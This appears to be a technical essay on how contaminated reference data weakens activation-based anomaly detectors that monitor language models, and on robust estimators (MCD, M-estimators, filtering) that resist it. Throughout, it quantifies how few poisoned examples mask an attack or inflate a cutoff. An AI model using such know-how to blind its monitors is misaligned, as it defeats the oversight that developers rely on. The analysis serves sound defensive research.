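| Share of reference set at one point | Greatest distance that escapes detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 4.9 |
| 2.5% | 6.2 |
| 4% | 9.8 |
| 4.9% | 32 |
| 5% | Unlimited |

The detector degrades fairly little at half the critical share of contamination. Most of the damage comes in the last percentage point before that threshold, so a test with 2% contamination would give a misleading impression of the effect of 5%.

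The cutoff rises with the number of dimensions, while the ceiling stays the same. Every direction adds to a normal input's squared distance, which averages p in p dimensions. With the 4,096-dimensional activations of a typical mid-sized language model, the 97.5% cutoff is about 4,275 and the critical share falls to about 0.023%, so 24 examples in a reference set of 100,000 are enough to reach it. The detector can even rate an attack as far more normal than ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of the reference set sits at one distant point, an attack at that point has a squared distance of at most 999, while normal inputs average about 4,100.

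Adding a small constant to every variance, a common remedy when a reference set is too small, does not change the ceiling. Reducing the number of dimensions helps more. If the detector first projects activations onto 100 directions, the cutoff is about 130 and the critical share rises to 0.77%, provided the attack is still visible in those directions.

### A cluster with some spread

These figures apply when all bad reference examples and later attacks produce identical activations, the clean data is Gaussian and plentiful enough to estimate C accurately, and the cutoff comes from theory. Identical activations are the least realistic of these conditions, because a trigger phrase appears in many different prompts.

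Suppose instead that the bad points form a cluster centred on v with the same covariance as the clean data. The contaminated covariance is now C + ε(1 − ε)vvᵀ. In each of the p − 1 directions unrelated to v, the cluster's points vary just as clean points do, and each direction contributes 1 to their average squared distance. The direction of v contributes at most (1 − ε)/ε, as long as the bad points are a minority. The average squared distance of the cluster therefore has the ceiling

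(p − 1) + (1 − ε)/ε

For a spread-out cluster in nine dimensions, the ceiling drops to the cutoff at about 8.3% contamination, compared with 5% for a cluster at a single point. In 4,096 dimensions, it drops to the cutoff at about 0.55%, more than 20 times the share needed for a single point. The spread-out cluster is harder to hide because its points vary in thousands of directions that the contamination has not stretched.

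This ceiling applies to an average, so individual points still fall on both sides of the cutoff. With 0.55% contamination in 4,096 dimensions, the detector flags about half of a distant cluster, and its AUROC is still about 0.92. Doubling the contamination to 1.1% reduces the share flagged to about 16%. Because real attacks are rare, a developer may accept only one false alarm in 10,000 normal inputs. At that stricter cutoff, about 0.29% contamination is enough to hide half the cluster.

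The real examples roughly agree with this calculation. In the Philips data, 75 bad parts out of 677 give a ceiling of 16.0 on the average squared distance, below the cutoff of 19.0. For the wines with 13 measurements, seven outliers out of 59 give a ceiling of 19.4, below the cutoff of 24.7, and the ordinary distances flagged none of them. With two measurements and eight outliers, the ceiling and the cutoff are both about 7.4, which fits the plot, where only a few wines looked mildly unusual. The actual outliers won't have had exactly the same spread as the other points, so the agreement is only a plausibility check.

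### Bad points that hide other anomalies

So far, the bad reference points have been in the same place as the later attacks. They can do more damage from farther away. If a share ε sits at a very distant point v, a new input at tv, which is a fraction t of the way there, has a squared distance of about

(t − ε)² / (ε(1 − ε))

If the bad reference points are ten times as far out as the attack, t is 0.1, and the share of bad points needed to hide the attack in nine dimensions falls from 5% to about 0.05%. The formula gives nearly the same result for t and −t because the ellipse stretches in both directions. Contamination can therefore also hide anomalies on the opposite side of the clean data, where there are no bad reference points.

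In practice, a network cannot produce activations with every combination of size and direction, and checking vector length would catch the crudest cases. Dividing each vector by its length, as Müller and Hein do, should also help, but bad points can still lie at a large Mahalanobis distance because of their direction alone.

Bad reference data can also hide anomalies from detectors that flag prediction errors. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) describes how outliers can pull a least-squares regression so strongly toward themselves that its errors no longer reveal them. The part of TMT that predicts how a layer will transform its input could fail in this way if attacks entered its reference runs, because it would learn to predict the transformation that the attacks cause.

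### Density-based detectors fail locally

In a density-based detector, bad reference points make their own region look normal but don't affect distant regions, because the detector doesn't fit a single ellipse that they could stretch. Contamination with one attack therefore won't hide a different attack elsewhere, but very few points can be enough to hide the first attack.

Some detectors score a new input by its distance from the k-th nearest reference point. Suppose k = 10. If nine bad reference examples lie where an attack will land, the tenth nearest is still a distant clean example, so the attack's score stays high. A tenth bad example brings the score close to zero. Collecting more clean data doesn't prevent this, because ten bad examples are enough whether the reference set contains 1,000 examples or a million. By contrast, a Mahalanobis detector with 4,096 dimensions would still flag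 a distant attack if ten in a million reference examples (0.001%) were bad.

The effect of bad examples depends somewhat on how the score is calculated. If the score averages the distances to all ten neighbours, each bad example lowers it a little, and the sudden drop disappears. With the local outlier factor, the damage also depends on how the number of nearby bad points compares with k. Raising k makes small groups of bad points less effective, but it also means overlooking small groups of normal inputs. If a developer increases k in proportion to the reference set, the attacker again needs a fixed share of the data.

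More accurate density estimation can make masking worse. Take a distant cluster that has the same shape as the clean data and makes up 0.1% of the reference set. A perfect model of this mixture assigns the cluster's points about a thousandth of the density of the corresponding clean points. In units of squared distance, that is a penalty of

2 ln((1 − ε)/ε) ≈ 13.8

In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distances of normal inputs have a standard deviation of about 90, so the penalty has little effect and the AUROC is about 0.54. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data detects the cluster easily, because it allows an extra squared distance of up to 999. Its poor fit to data with two clusters helps detection here. A normalizing flow trained on real activations would be far from perfect, but it becomes more vulnerable to this problem as it learns small clusters more accurately.

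### How good inputs come to look bad

Swamping occurs when the contaminated fit is too narrow in some direction or has the wrong orientation. Two dimensions are again enough for an example. Let the clean data have mean 0, variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation, and put 20% of the reference set at (10, 10). The normal input (1.75, −1.75) has a squared distance of 6.1 under the clean fit, inside the 97.5% cutoff of 7.4. The contaminated fit has its mean at (2, 2), a variance of 16.8 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.95. It describes a long ellipse running diagonally through the bad points:

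| Input | Squared distance, clean fit | Squared distance, contaminated fit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, at (1.75, −1.75) | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Bad, at (10, 10) | 200 | 3.9 |

The detector now flags the normal input and passes the bad one. The normal input has a high first coordinate and a low second one. That was unremarkable while the coordinates were uncorrelated, but the bad points have introduced a correlation that this input doesn't fit.

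The damage to the normal input is much smaller than the damage to the bad one, and this is true in general. If bad points make up a share ε of the reference set, they cannot raise a normal input's squared distance from D² to more than

(D² + ε) / (1 − ε)

wherever they are. With 20% contamination, the increase is at most 25% plus 0.25. Bad points can stretch the ellipse without limit, but they can shrink it only by taking up room in the average. They contribute nothing to the variance in directions where they all agree with the mean, so the variance there falls by a factor of 1 − ε.

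A change of that size affects only inputs near the boundary in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions nearly every normal input is near the boundary, because squared distances average 4,096 and the cutoff is only 4% higher. If 1% of the reference set sits at one distant point, the share of normal inputs above the theoretical cutoff rises from 2.5% to about 6%. At 4.2% contamination, the detector flags about half of all normal inputs, while an attack at that distant point would have a squared distance of about 23, far below the cutoff.

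A developer can correct this false alarm rate by scoring fresh normal inputs and raising the cutoff until it flags only 2.5% of them. But the bad reference points still mask anomalies, and the higher cutoff lets through some others. A normal false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that the reference set is clean. If the bad cluster has the same spread as the clean data, false alarms may not increase at all, even before the correction.

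Bad reference points can make normal inputs look anomalous, an effect called swamping, but some density-based detectors are more exposed to it than others. Adding points cannot lengthen the distance from an input to its k-th nearest neighbour, so a detector that applies a fixed cutoff to that distance will not start flagging a normal input because of them. The local outlier factor is more vulnerable because it compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. For example, a normal input might sit in a loose group whose members are about 1 unit apart. If someone adds a clump of bad points, only 0.01 apart and slightly closer to the input than its usual neighbours, the clump becomes the input's neighbourhood. The detector then compares a spacing of about 1 around the input with a spacing of 0.01 around its neighbours, and the score rises from about 1 to about 100.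 Filters meant to remove bad training data can also delete clean examples that are unusual.

### Breakdown points for detection rules

Statisticians have formal worst-case measures of masking and swamping. Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, define an outlier as an observation in a region where the model for good data places only a very small probability. Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, adapt their definitions by starting with n observations and adding k outliers in the worst possible positions.

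- The masking breakdown point is the smallest share k/(n + k) at which the rule can miss an outlier no matter how extreme it is.
- The swamping breakdown point is the smallest share at which the rule can classify a non-outlying observation as an arbitrarily extreme outlier.

These differ from an estimator's breakdown point, which concerns the mean or covariance itself. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives that breakdown point as 1/n for the mean and 1/2 for the median. One bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, but a detector built on the mean may still flag that value.

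A single bad reference point can hide any anomaly from an ordinary Mahalanobis detector, however extreme the anomaly, if the point lies far enough beyond it to stretch the ellipse over it. The masking breakdown point therefore shrinks towards zero as the reference set grows. Swamping never breaks the detector in the formal sense, because added points can raise a normal input's score only so far, but a detector that flags half of all normal inputs would still be of little use.

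Repeatedly removing the most extreme reference point and refitting until nothing looks extreme will remove a lone distant point, but can miss a group of outliers. Schultze and Pawlitschko analysed such procedures for exponential data, a common model for component lifetimes. The score is the largest observation divided by an estimate of scale. When that estimate is the mean, the worst arrangement is to put all k outliers at one distant point. With n normal observations, the score then cannot exceed (n + k)/k, so the procedure may stop at its first step and leave all the outliers in.

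That rule's masking breakdown point also tends to zero as the sample grows, though slowly. A larger sample contains more extreme good values, so the cutoff has to rise to keep the chance of any false alarm fixed. With that chance at 5%, the cutoff is about 9.9 for 1,000 observations and 16.8 for a million, which gives breakdown points of about 10% and 6%. Replacing the mean with a rescaled median raises the masking breakdown point to 1/2 for any sample size, because the median stays among the good observations as long as they are the majority. The swamping breakdown point is at least 1/2 for both versions of the rule.

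*The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules* (Becker and Gather, 1997) extended the analysis to data with several measurements and examined how the estimators' breakdown points affect masking. The 1999 version showed that estimators with a high breakdown point protect a rule against complete failure by masking. The rule can still make serious errors, so *The Largest Nonidentifiable Outlier* (Becker and Gather) compared robust rules by how far from the centre an outlier can lie and still go undetected. These distances are similar to those in the nine-dimensional table above. *The Maximum Asymptotic Bias of Outlier Identifiers* (Becker and Gather, 1998) proved that a high breakdown point does not by itself bound a rule's worst-case bias in large samples.

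## What share of bad data can a robust fit withstand?

A robust fit can tolerate bad data in almost half of its reference set, but only in the sense that the bad points cannot move its mean and covariance arbitrarily far from the values that clean data would give. The rest of the detector may be much more fragile, since a cutoff taken from the reference scores can fail at about 1% contamination, however good the fit is.

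### The breakdown point

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) starts with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. The mean is 6.29 and the median is 6.28. If someone misplaces the decimal point in 6.31 and records 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65 and the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 25.41, but the median doesn't change. The median absolute deviation, a robust alternative to the standard deviation, also stays the same, at 0.044. It is the median distance from the median, rescaled to match the standard deviation on Gaussian data.

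The breakdown point puts a number on this difference. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and Donoho and Huber gave the usual version for finite samples in 1983. An adversary may replace any m of the n points in a dataset X with arbitrary values, producing a dataset X′. The breakdown point of an estimator T is the smallest share that lets the adversary move the estimate as far as they like:

ε*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ = ∞ }

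Here "sup" means the largest change that any choice of X′ can produce. For the mean, the answer is 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme value is enough. For the median, it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. If an adversary replaces two of five measurements with extremely large values, the middle of the sorted list is still a genuine measurement. Replacing three puts a bad value there.

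*Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) defines two ways a covariance matrix can break, based on its largest and smallest eigenvalues, which are the variances along the longest and shortest axes of the fitted ellipse. Explosion, the extreme form of masking, occurs when the largest eigenvalue grows without limit. Distances along that axis then shrink towards zero, so anomalies there look normal. Implosion, the extreme form of swamping, occurs when the smallest eigenvalue falls to zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and even tiny departures from the mean can look enormous.

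Replacing one data point can make the ordinary covariance matrix explode, but making it implode takes n − p replacements, where n is the number of points and p is the number of dimensions. An adversary has to put nearly all the data on one flat surface to flatten the ellipse completely. Activation-based detectors generally use ordinary estimates, so they share the first weakness. Johnston and colleagues compute the plain mean and covariance of their trusted examples, and *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* uses the plain mean and standard deviation of each coordinate.

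Robust estimates of spread can be more prone to implosion (collapsing to zero), especially when values repeat. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a sample of eleven numbers in which 1.3 appears five times. Changing one other value to 1.3 makes more than half the values identical, and the median absolute deviation drops to zero. Most sparse-autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs, so the median absolute deviation of a typical feature would be zero even in clean data.

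### The minimum covariance determinant

The robust distances in the Philips and wine examples came from the minimum covariance determinant estimator, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. The user picks h between n/2 and n. The estimator finds the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and computes the mean and covariance from those points alone. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the fitted ellipsoid, so the chosen points are the h most tightly packed.

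In the two-dimensional swamping example, 20% of the reference set is at (10, 10). With 100 reference points and h = 75, a typical set of 75 clean points has a covariance determinant of about 1. Replacing one of them with a bad point raises it to about 3.6, which is why the method avoids bad points.

Checking every possible subset is out of the question, since there are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 75 points from 100. The FastMCD algorithm, from 1999, searches for a good subset as follows:

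1. Draw p + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure every point's Mahalanobis distance from that fit, keep the h nearest points, and compute a new mean and covariance from them. Repeat this "concentration step" until the h points stop changing.
3. Do the same from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest determinant. Multiply its covariance by a constant, because leaving out the outermost points makes the spread look too small.
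4. Measure all distances again from this raw fit. Drop the points beyond the 97.5% chi-square cutoff and compute a final mean and covariance from the rest, again with a correction for the missing tail.

Hubert and colleagues explain in their 2017 review that a concentration step can never increase the determinant, so the search always converges, though it may converge to a subset that does not have the smallest determinant. With the five length measurements and h = 3, suppose the search starts from the three largest values, 6.28, 6.34 and 63.1. Their mean is 25.24, and the three values nearest to it are 6.34, 6.28 and 6.27, so the first step removes the erroneous 63.1. The new mean is 6.30, the same three values are still the nearest, and the search stops. But 6.25, 6.27 and 6.28 are closer together, and the search would find them only from a different start.

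A small random starting set is more likely to contain only clean points. In the two-dimensional example, three random points are all clean about half the time, but 75 almost never are.

In a large sample with h = 0.75n, the robust fits compare with the earlier ones as follows (in squared distances):

| Fit | Normal input at (1.75, −1.75) | Bad point at (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 6.1 | 200 |
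| Ordinary fit to contaminated data | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Minimum covariance determinant, raw | 4.0 | 132 |
| Minimum covariance determinant, reweighted | 5.7 | 185 |

With the same cutoff of 7.4, both robust fits get both inputs right, and the reweighted fit is close to the clean one.

### Choosing h

If no more than p clean points lie on any one flat surface, which is almost certain for continuous data, the breakdown point of the raw estimator is

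min(n − h + 1, h − p) / n

The two terms are the numbers of bad points that can cause explosion and implosion, respectively. With n − h + 1 bad points, only h − 1 good ones remain, so every subset of h points contains a bad one that can be arbitrarily far away. With h − p bad points, an adversary can place them on a flat surface with p good points, which gives a subset of h points whose covariance matrix has a determinant of zero. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, h = 505 gives the highest possible breakdown point, 49.5%, while h = 750 gives 25.1%. Reweighting doesn't lower either figure.

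Ignoring good data makes the estimate noisier. Statisticians measure this cost as efficiency: an estimator with 20% efficiency needs about five times as much clean Gaussian data as the ordinary estimator to be equally precise. These are the figures for estimating covariance in ten dimensions:

| | h near n/2 | h = 0.75n |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown point | about 50% | about 25% |
| Efficiency, raw | 20.5% | 45.9% |
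| Efficiency, reweighted | 82% | 88% |

Reweighting recovers most of the efficiency lost with a higher breakdown point, so efficiency alone gives little reason to avoid one. Hubert and colleagues still typically use h = 0.75n, and their 2008 paper cites an earlier judgement that 10% of outliers is quite common. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend setting h close to n/2 only when a large share of the data may be bad. The estimator works best with at least five examples per dimension, which means more than 20,000 examples for activations with 4,096 coordinates.

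### Why one half is the limit

The minimum covariance determinant is affine equivariant, so shifting, rotating or stretching all the data changes the estimate in the same way. This is a reasonable property to require for activations, because the origin and units of their coordinates are arbitrary for anomaly detection. Affine equivariance also rules out a breakdown point above one half.

Davies and Gather use a symmetry in their proof. They start with an even number of reference points and shift half of them by a distance t. They then shift the whole new dataset back by t, which returns the first half to its original position and displaces the other half in the opposite direction. Each of the two resulting datasets differs from the original in only half of its points. Equivariance requires the two datasets' estimates to be exactly t apart, so they cannot both stay near the original estimate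 as t grows.

For example, the values 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1001.3, 1001.5 and 1001.8 could be three good measurements near 1.5 and three bad ones near 1001.5, or the reverse, and we can't tell which from the values alone.

The limit for covariance is slightly lower, at ⌊(n − p + 1)/2⌋/n. Any p points lie on a common flat surface, and stretching the space away from that surface does not move them, so the adversary only has to corrupt half of the remaining n − p. The minimum covariance determinant reaches this limit, so no other affine equivariant estimator can improve on it. For more than 20 years, researchers did not know whether the estimate of the centre could do better. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Rousseeuw, 2005) proved that the estimate faces the same limit unless it sometimes falls on the edge of the data or outside it.

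Estimators that give up equivariance can have a breakdown point above one half, but some of them are useless, such as one that always returns zero and so has a breakdown point of 1. More usefully, Davies and Gather (2005) point out that prior knowledge of the range where the centre must lie also allows a breakdown point of 1. A developer who can vouch for even a few examples has this kind of knowledge, because they can use those examples to tell which of two clusters is the normal one.

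### Bounded errors can still be large

Below the breakdown point, the error is bounded, but the bound may be too large to be useful. For example, if the clean data is Gaussian and a share ε of all the data is bad and lies far to the right, the median moves to the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of the clean data. The error is then 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination, 0.43 at 25%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%.

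The minimum covariance determinant can go wrong by much more if the bad points are tightly packed, because it looks for tightly packed points. Suppose that all the bad examples produce identical activations in ten dimensions. Including them in the subset stretches the ellipse in one direction and shrinks it in the other nine. If they aren't too far away, the shrinking wins and the estimator prefers a subset that contains them. For clean Gaussian data, the approximate distances at which this stops are:

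| Share of identical bad points | h | Bad points enter the fit up to a distance of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75n | about 8 |
| 20% | 0.75n | about 25 |
| 40% | n/2 | more than 1,500 |

All three shares are below the estimator's breakdown point. In the first two cases, the final fit fails to flag the bad points at distances where a clean fit, with its cutoff of about 4.5, would easily flag them. This still improves on the ordinary fit, which misses bad points at any distance when they make up such a share of the data. But an attacker could produce such a cluster by repeating nearly the same prompt many times, and the effect gets stronger with more dimensions.

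A second measure of robustness, the influence function, gives the change in an estimate per unit of contamination at a point x, as the amount of contamination shrinks to zero. For the mean, it grows without limit as x moves away from the centre. For the minimum covariance determinant, it is bounded, and sufficiently distant points have no influence on the estimated centre. An attacker who wants to shift the centre therefore does better with moderately unusual points than with extreme ones. Distant points still have a fixed influence on the estimated variances, which is why the bad point in the two-dimensional example scored 185 instead of 200.

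Even a perfect robust fit only restores the detector that clean data would have produced. So no robust estimator could help on the Sentiment task, where Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance even with clean data. High dimensionality also limits the clean detector. In 4,096 dimensions, a Gaussian fitted to clean data with the usual 97.5% cutoff misses about half of anomalies that lie 13 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction.

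The breakdown point also counts whole examples, so it can be misleading when errors affect single coordinates. Hubert and colleagues calculate that if each coordinate has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 51% of examples contain at least one error in 14 dimensions, and 97% do in 70. The minimum covariance determinant then has no clean majority of examples to fit. A poisoned prompt is more likely to change many coordinates at once, which the usual breakdown point covers, but faulty recording of activations could produce scattered errors.

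### When a minority is legitimate

The minimum covariance determinant assumes that normal data forms a single elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle and contains most of the points. Any point outside the cloud counts as an outlier, whatever the reason, as the galaxies did in the sky survey. Rousseeuw and Hubert say analysts should investigate such points, not simply delete them.

A robust fit would probably undo Feng and colleagues' remedy for false alarms on Swahili, which worked because a few distant points can strongly affect an ordinary covariance matrix. The robust fit would very probably give the 20 added conversations zero weight, and the false alarms would return. Discarding the 20 conversations would be right if they were attacks. The estimator applies the same rule in both cases, so someone has to look at what it discards.

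A larger minority creates a worse problem. If 60% of the reference set is English prose and 40% is computer code, an estimator with h near n/2 may fit only the prose and treat all the code as anomalous. Setting h = 0.75n forces some of the code into the fit, but the fit may still describe the code poorly. A developer could model each kind of text as a separate cluster, but would then have to decide which clusters are legitimate, and one of them could consist of attacks.

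### A robust fit with a fragile cutoff

Many detectors set their cutoff at a high percentile of the reference scores. Suppose the fit is perfect and a developer sets the cutoff at the 990th smallest of 1,000 reference scores, to flag about 1% of normal inputs. If 11 of the examples are bad and score higher than all the clean ones, the cutoff is a bad example's score, and whoever supplied those examples can push it as high as they like. In a large reference set, the breakdown point of a 99th-percentile cutoff is therefore 1%. The interquartile range, a measure of spread based on the 25th and 75th percentiles, breaks at 25% for the same reason.

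A robust fit does not protect the cutoff from bad data, and it can make the problem worse by giving distant bad points high scores, which raise the cutoff. The lower the developer sets the target false-alarm rate, the fewer bad examples it takes to raise the cutoff. With a target of one false alarm in 10,000 normal inputs, which may be necessary when misbehaviour is rare, 11 bad examples in 100,000 are enough.

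Smaller amounts of contamination make the detector too lenient without breaking it. If the target false positive rate is α and a share ε of the reference examples is bad and outscores all the clean ones, the actual rate is

(α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With a target false positive rate of 1% and contamination of 0.5%, the detector flags only about 0.5% of normal inputs, so it misses more anomalies. Bad examples with low scores reduce the cutoff instead, but their effect is much weaker. They can raise the false positive rate to at most α/(1 − ε), or 1.25% when a fifth of the examples are bad.

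Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the damage on images. Their detector used activations from an image classifier, the normal images came from the CIFAR-10 collection, and the anomalies came from six other collections. They used conformal calibration, which flags an input if its score ranks high enough among the reference scores and so amounts to a percentile cutoff. The target false positive rate was 1%. They compared detection rates with those from the uncleaned reference set:

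| Contamination | False positives, uncleaned set | Detections, all bad examples removed | Detections, top 50 scores checked by hand | False positives, top scores dropped unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times | 1.52 times | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times | 1.79 times | 3.6% |

All the scores came from the same detector, so the differences are due to the cutoff alone. At 5% contamination, a clean reference set would have nearly doubled the number of anomalies caught. Contamination didn't make the cutoff useless, because many anomalies scored no higher than normal images. With a better detector or a deliberate attacker, the scores would overlap less, and the cutoff could miss every anomaly.

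Dropping the highest scores without checking them caused too many false alarms, because some came from unusual but normal images. Checking the top 50 by hand and removing only the true anomalies worked much better. Checking 50 randomly chosen images instead and ranking inputs against them caught no anomalies, because 50 examples are too few to show that an input is in the top 1%. That takes at least 99 reference examples, and showing that it is in the top 0.01% takes at least 9,999.

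Bashari and colleagues assume that the contamination is not adversarial. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that the false alarm rate can exceed its target if the contamination is adversarial or also enters the data used to train the score. The second condition applies to a developer who fits and calibrates a detector on the same user traffic.

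### Cutoffs from theory

A cutoff from the chi-square distribution avoids this weakness, because it depends only on the number of dimensions. Combining it with a robust fit gives a detector that a small share of bad data cannot break. But the cutoff is correct only if the activations are Gaussian, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Llama 3 8B at three depths. Values entering each of the model's main processing blocks were roughly Gaussian, while values inside the blocks had a sharper peak and heavier tails, close to a Laplace distribution. *Expected Attention* (2025) also reports approximately Gaussian activations, with a few extreme outliers. A Laplace variable falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian one.

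The cutoff assumes that the coordinates are jointly Gaussian, which they may not be even if each one is bell-shaped. Müller and Hein found much heavier tails than a Gaussian's in several image classifiers, although one model roughly matched the theory. In 4,096 dimensions, small departures from a joint Gaussian have large effects. Suppose activations are Gaussian except that their overall scale varies by about 5% from input to input. Squared distances then vary by about 10%, but the 97.5% cutoff is only 4% above their average. The detector would flag about a third of normal inputs instead of 2.5%.

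A compromise is to set the cutoff a fixed number of median absolute deviations above the median reference score. Bad data cannot push that cutoff arbitrarily high until it makes up about half of the reference set. The developer still has to assume how far normal scores extend beyond the middle, because the only direct evidence about the top 1% of normal scores is at the top of the reference set, mixed with the bad examples.

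## Do robust guarantees hold in thousands of dimensions?

Robust guarantees hold for the mean in thousands of dimensions, with an amount of data that a large developer could collect. Guarantees for the covariance, which matters more to a Mahalanobis detector, require far more data. Even with a perfect covariance estimate, the detector can miss a very large shift in a single direction.

### Too few examples

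The real datasets in which robust distances exposed hidden outliers had between two and 13 measurements per example, while the activations of a mid-sized language model have 4,096. The minimum covariance determinant estimator looks for the subset of h examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. If h is no larger than the number of dimensions p, every subset has a determinant of zero, so the estimator cannot distinguish between them. Hubert and colleagues therefore require more than 2p examples, or more than 8,192 here, and prefer five per dimension, or 20,480.

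The search also gets harder with more dimensions, because FastMCD relies on some of its random starts being free of bad examples. With 1% contamination, a start of three examples in two dimensions is clean 97% of the time, but a start of 4,097 examples in 4,096 dimensions is clean only about once in 10¹⁸ draws. The search can still recover from a start with a few bad examples, but Hubert and colleagues warn that the existing algorithms are slower and less robust in high dimensions. A newer version replaces the random starts with six fixed ones. One uses correlations between the ranks of the values, which a single extreme value can hardly affect.

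For reference sets with fewer examples than dimensions, Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, blend each subset's covariance matrix S(H) with a fixed target matrix T:

K(H) = ρT + (1 − ρ)·c·S(H)

The factor c corrects for the outer points that the subset leaves out, as in the original method. The algorithm first rescales every coordinate by its median and a robust measure of spread, so the identity matrix is a reasonable target. It then uses the smallest weight ρ that keeps the largest variance in any direction within 50 times the smallest, and searches for the subset that minimizes the determinant of K(H). Bad points cannot make this ellipse collapse, however many there are, because the target keeps every variance above a floor. They can still stretch it if fewer than h examples are clean.

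In one of their simulations, Boudt and colleagues had 200 examples in 400 dimensions and put the outliers 50 units from the centre. These are the mean squared errors of the covariance entries:

| Estimator | No outliers | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised determinant, h = n/2 | 0.0083 | 0.0097 | 0.0106 |
| Regularised determinant, h = 0.75n | 0.0053 | 0.0062 | 0.58 |
| Ledoit–Wolf (regularised, not robust) | 0.0007 | 2.98 | 14.7 |

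Outliers barely affect the robust versions as long as h does not exceed the number of clean examples. On clean data, their error is roughly eight to twelve times that of the Ledoit–Wolf estimate. In a real dataset of 39 petrol samples with 226 measurements each, the method identified exactly the six samples that contained added ethanol.

The table might suggest more theoretical support than exists. *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) notes that nobody can prove a breakdown value, the formal guarantee of robustness, for *minimum covariance* searches that try only some subsets. The evidence that they are robust comes from simulations. The floor on the variances also makes some attacks harder to detect. Suppose the widest direction of the clean data has 10,000 times the variance of the narrowest, and an attack moves the activations ten standard deviations along the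 narrowest. Limiting the ratio to 50 multiplies the narrowest variance by about 200, so the same shift counts as only 0.7 standard deviations. Harmless shifts along that direction would shrink by the same factor, which would reduce false alarms.

### Bad points on a common plane

M-estimators of scatter avoid the search over subsets. They are weighted covariance matrices that give distant examples less weight, but the estimate itself determines which examples are distant. The algorithm therefore has to find a matrix V that satisfies

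V = (1/n) Σᵢ u(sᵢ)(xᵢ − t)(xᵢ − t)ᵀ

where t is a fixed centre, sᵢ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of example i under V, and u is the weight function. The product s·u(s) measures an example's influence, and it has an upper limit K.

After whitening with V, this equation requires the examples' influence along each direction to average exactly 1. Summed over all p directions, their influence must therefore average p, which is possible only if K is greater than p.

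Suppose that a share ε of the examples lies far out on one line through the centre. Each has an influence close to K along that line. If εK is greater than 1, they exceed the budget for that direction, and the equation balances only if V stretches until they no longer look distant. If they move farther out, V stretches further.

Since K is greater than p, a share of 1/p is always enough to do this. Tyler (1986), in *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, showed that the breakdown point is the smaller of 1/K and 1 − p/K, so it never exceeds 1/(p + 1). This limit is 10% in nine dimensions and 0.024% in 4,096. The second figure is almost the same as the share of bad data that can hide a distant point from an ordinary Mahalanobis detector, so the M-estimator offers little extra protection in this worst case.

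The weakness comes mainly from bad points that lie on a common plane or line through the centre. Tyler found that some M-estimators tolerate nearly 50% contamination when the bad points are not arranged this way. This may not help with activations, because a trigger could push many different prompts in much the same direction. But bad points arranged this way also make the estimate far longer in some directions than in others, and Tyler suggested looking for them along the longest directions.

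### The filtering algorithm

Thirty years later, computer scientists turned a similar idea into algorithms with guarantees against a powerful adversary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls the setting the strong contamination model. The adversary inspects all n clean examples and replaces up to εn of them with any points it likes. The algorithm sees only the altered set. In Huber's older model, the adversary can only add points and chooses them without seeing the clean data. Someone who sends malicious prompts to a chat service can add examples but can't delete other people's, so a guarantee for the strong model covers that attack and stronger ones. The guarantee applies only to contamination of the reference set, not to a backdoor in the monitored model or to inputs an attacker later crafts to evade the detector.

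Suppose clean data come from a spherical Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical point lies √4096 = 64 units from the mean. Discarding points at implausible distances won't remove bad points that are also 64 units from the mean. If these bad points make up 5% of the data and all lie in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 units.

Taking the median of each coordinate doesn't solve the problem. If 5% of the points are bad and all lie on one side, they shift a single median by up to about 0.066. The adversary can do this to all 4,096 coordinates at once, for a combined error of about 0.066 × √4,096 ≈ 4.2. In both cases, the error grows with √p, where p is the number of coordinates.

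Each bad point is at an ordinary distance, but the group is easy to detect because it adds about 0.05 × 64² ≈ 205 to the variance along its direction, where clean data has a variance of 1. More generally, a share ε of bad points can move the mean by δ only if the points lie δ/ε away on average, which adds at least δ²/ε to the variance. Bad points scattered in random directions may escape detection, but they largely cancel out and barely move the mean.

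The filtering algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current examples, and find the direction with the greatest variance.
2. If that variance is close to what clean data would produce, stop and return the mean.
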